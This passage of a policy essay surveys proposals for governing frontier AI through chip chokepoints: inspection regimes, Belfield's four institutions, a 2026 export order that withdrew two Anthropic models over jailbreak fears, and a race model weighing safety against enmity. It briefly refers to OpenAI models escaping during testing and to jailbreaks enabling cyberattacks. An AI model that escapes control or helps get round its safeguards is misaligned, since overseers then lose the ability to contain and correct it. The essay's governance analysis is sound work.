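5. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer hands over its code and gives inspectors supervised access to its data. One American and one Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve it in writing.
6. Countries outside the agreement get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them tries to build superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project.

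The definition of a cluster also includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, so it covers groups of chips that a count of H100-equivalents alone would miss. For example, fourteen of Nvidia's H20s count as only about two H100-equivalents, but they would need monitoring because they have 1,344 gigabytes of memory in total.

The United States would have to give up the most. Its companies would have to stop the work that has made them valuable, since the limit is one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centers, and the country would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. China would have to let American inspectors into its own data centers and put its new chip factories under the same tracking. Because American companies could keep running the better models they had already trained, on several times as many chips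 as China has, China might also suspect a trap, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan.

Taiwan's position is awkward because it makes most of the chips, and China doesn't accept it as a state. Nuclear controls offer a precedent, because Taiwan lets IAEA inspectors in under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, even though it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

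Under this plan, TSMC's cooperation would let the coalition count new chips as they were made, and ASML's could keep outsiders from building a rival factory. But these chokepoints wouldn't make the two main members keep to the deal. If the United States openly withdrew, its companies would still have millions of chips and could resume frontier training within days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem of short breakout times. They say that destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

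The plan has other drawbacks. It concentrates AI hardware under government supervision, tracks researchers and bans some of their work. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because a few people could control a superintelligence. They also concede that neither government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

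### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and one of Sastry's co-authors, proposes a less drastic plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The paper describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades. He wants frontier AI development to continue under supervision, so none of the four would halt it.

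| Institution | Needs from the United States | Needs from China |
|---|---|---|
| National rules for very large training runs | A regulator that can refuse permission | Similar rules of its own |
| An International AI Agency | Inspectors in its data centers | Nothing at first |
| A Secure Chips Agreement | Chip exports that depend on the buyer's safety rules | Acceptance of inspections, if it wants chips |
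| A joint project with allies | Leadership, and a merger of its companies' efforts | Nothing at first, then an agreement with the project |

National rules would apply to training runs of about 10²⁶ operations or more. A company would first have to notify the government of a planned run. Later it would have to argue in writing that the run was acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power plant does, and the regulator might have to approve it. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report how their data centers were used. Eventually, a regulator could block a release until it had seen enough independent tests. A company that refused to cooperate wouldn't be allowed to build up a large stock of chips.

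The International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards, check that countries followed them and share the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to start with light checks, such as comparing companies' published promises with what they do. Data center inspections would come much later, as the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its inspection model. He thinks the agency would probably begin with only American allies because of hostility between the United States and China, China's anger at the chip controls and fears of Chinese spying.

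Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had certified. They would begin with a chip registry, which Belfield thinks could rely on reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add random audits, followed by security features on the chips, and finally tie sales to certification. None of the six companies would know how many chips Huawei was making, so the registry would cover China's purchases better than its production.

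The joint project would bring frontier training into a few heavily guarded sites run by the United States, its allies and their companies. It would begin as a pilot and later absorb the remaining private efforts. That would remove the competition between American companies, which chip controls do not affect. It would also put a great deal of power in one organization, with no competitor to expose its mistakes.

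Of the four, the national rules and the joint project act most directly on the developers that could build a misaligned system. Neither really needs a chokepoint, because the United States can already regulate companies on its own territory. Chokepoints matter more for getting other countries to join. They also help members verify that nobody is cheating, which a national law can't do alone.

When Belfield wrote, the Biden administration already required companies to report their largest training runs. The Trump administration rescinded Biden-era requirements, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, so the United States moved away from even that first step.

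### The order of June 12

The US government then intervened by another route. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that evening to make sure it complied.

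Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. They were apparently worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could let unapproved users launch cyberattacks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. On this view, export law had become a system for licensing AI models, with no published tests or thresholds.

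The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. By then OpenAI had agreed, under government pressure, to release GPT-5.6 first to a limited group that federal officials had vetted. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed a framework for such releases in early August but didn't publish it. The framework is officially voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says outsiders don't know which models it covers.

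The order shows that Washington can act against a leading American developer within hours, without restricting any chips. Closing the gap for rented chips took eighteen months from the decision to drop the diffusion rule. But the order was a response to misuse, and it controlled who could use the models. Anthropic kept its hardware, and the order did not stop it from training its next model. OpenAI's escapes happened during testing, before any release, so a similar order would have come too late to prevent them.

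The limits of the government's legal power are also unclear. Shortly before the order, Just Security argued that officials couldn't require licenses for AI models without a law authorizing them to, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. Export law gave the department some legal basis, at least for foreigners, and Anthropic complied.

OpenAI's September pause was different in almost every way. The company chose to stop and chose when to resume, and no outside inspector had to confirm that it had stopped. The rest of the industry was free to continue. The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI could have confirmed or even enforced the pause, but no rule required them to. OpenAI has since said it will push for international rules on when AI development should slow or stop, but that promise is hard to test until such rules exist.

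### What the holders want

Both episodes turned on what somebody wanted. Chip chokepoints give the United States several options, and by December 2026 it had used them very unevenly:

| What chip control makes possible | What the United States had done |
|---|---|
| Keep chips from Chinese companies | Restricted most, but licensed some H20s and H200s |
| Check where chips are | Debated a bill that Congress hadn't passed |
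| Limit training by American companies | Published no limit |
| Let other countries verify a limit | Nothing |

The pattern fits a government that worries mostly about rivals and misuse. Better tracking of chips would make a cap on training easier to enforce, but it wouldn't make American leaders want one. If they came to fear misalignment, they could restrict their own companies by law, and would need chip controls mainly to restrict everyone else.

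The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory make their own demands, such as selling only to developers that meet a safety standard. But they would probably lose a dispute with the United States over those demands, since the Dutch could delay American demands in the talks over ASML but not refuse them.

### Does denial sharpen the race?

The most serious objection to chip controls is that they could make misalignment more likely. A country denied chips may treat AI as a contest for survival and cut corners on safety, and its rivals may then do the same.

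Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in 2016, which Scher and colleagues cite. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so a rival that is behind by Δ can still win if its safety level is lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The other side's safe win is worth 1 − e, where *e* measures enmity. If each side knows how good the other is, the rival compares:

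value of overtaking ≈ s − Δ

value of letting the leader win = s × (1 − e)

Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than Δ ÷ e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

Denying chips to a rival increases both the lead and the enmity. In an invented example, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.6. If the controls raise the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 0.6, the leader's safety level can rise to 0.67. If enmity rises to 0.8, the safety level can be only 0.5, and the controls have made a disaster more likely. The two sides disagree about whether the added enmity outweighs the added lead.

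There is good evidence that the controls have increased hostility. China responded with its own restrictions on rare earths, and Belfield lists Chinese objections to the controls among the reasons China might stay out of an international agency. He also accepts that denying access to chips encourages smuggling, domestic chipmaking and algorithms that need less computing power. In 2024 he wrote that smuggling was small and insignificant, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

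Talk of a race also makes it harder to restrain American companies. When the government limited the release of new models in June, RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that the limits could slow American innovation and give Chinese competitors a victory.

However, China was already funding its own chip industry in 2014, long before the controls. The best Chinese models are still some months behind American ones, and Chinese companies would probably be closer without the controls. OpenAI was also able to pause twice in 2026 while the controls were in force. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, which people don't usually do when they think a rival is about to overtake them.

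The evidence that hostility has grown is much stronger than the evidence that it has made any developer less careful. Competition between American companies may be doing more damage, and it would continue if the controls ended.

The United States could also reduce hostility without giving China chips unconditionally. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a country regain access to chips by accepting inspections, much as a country can qualify for nuclear trade. The United States could have tried something like this when it decided to sell China the H200, but it asked for a 25 percent fee instead.
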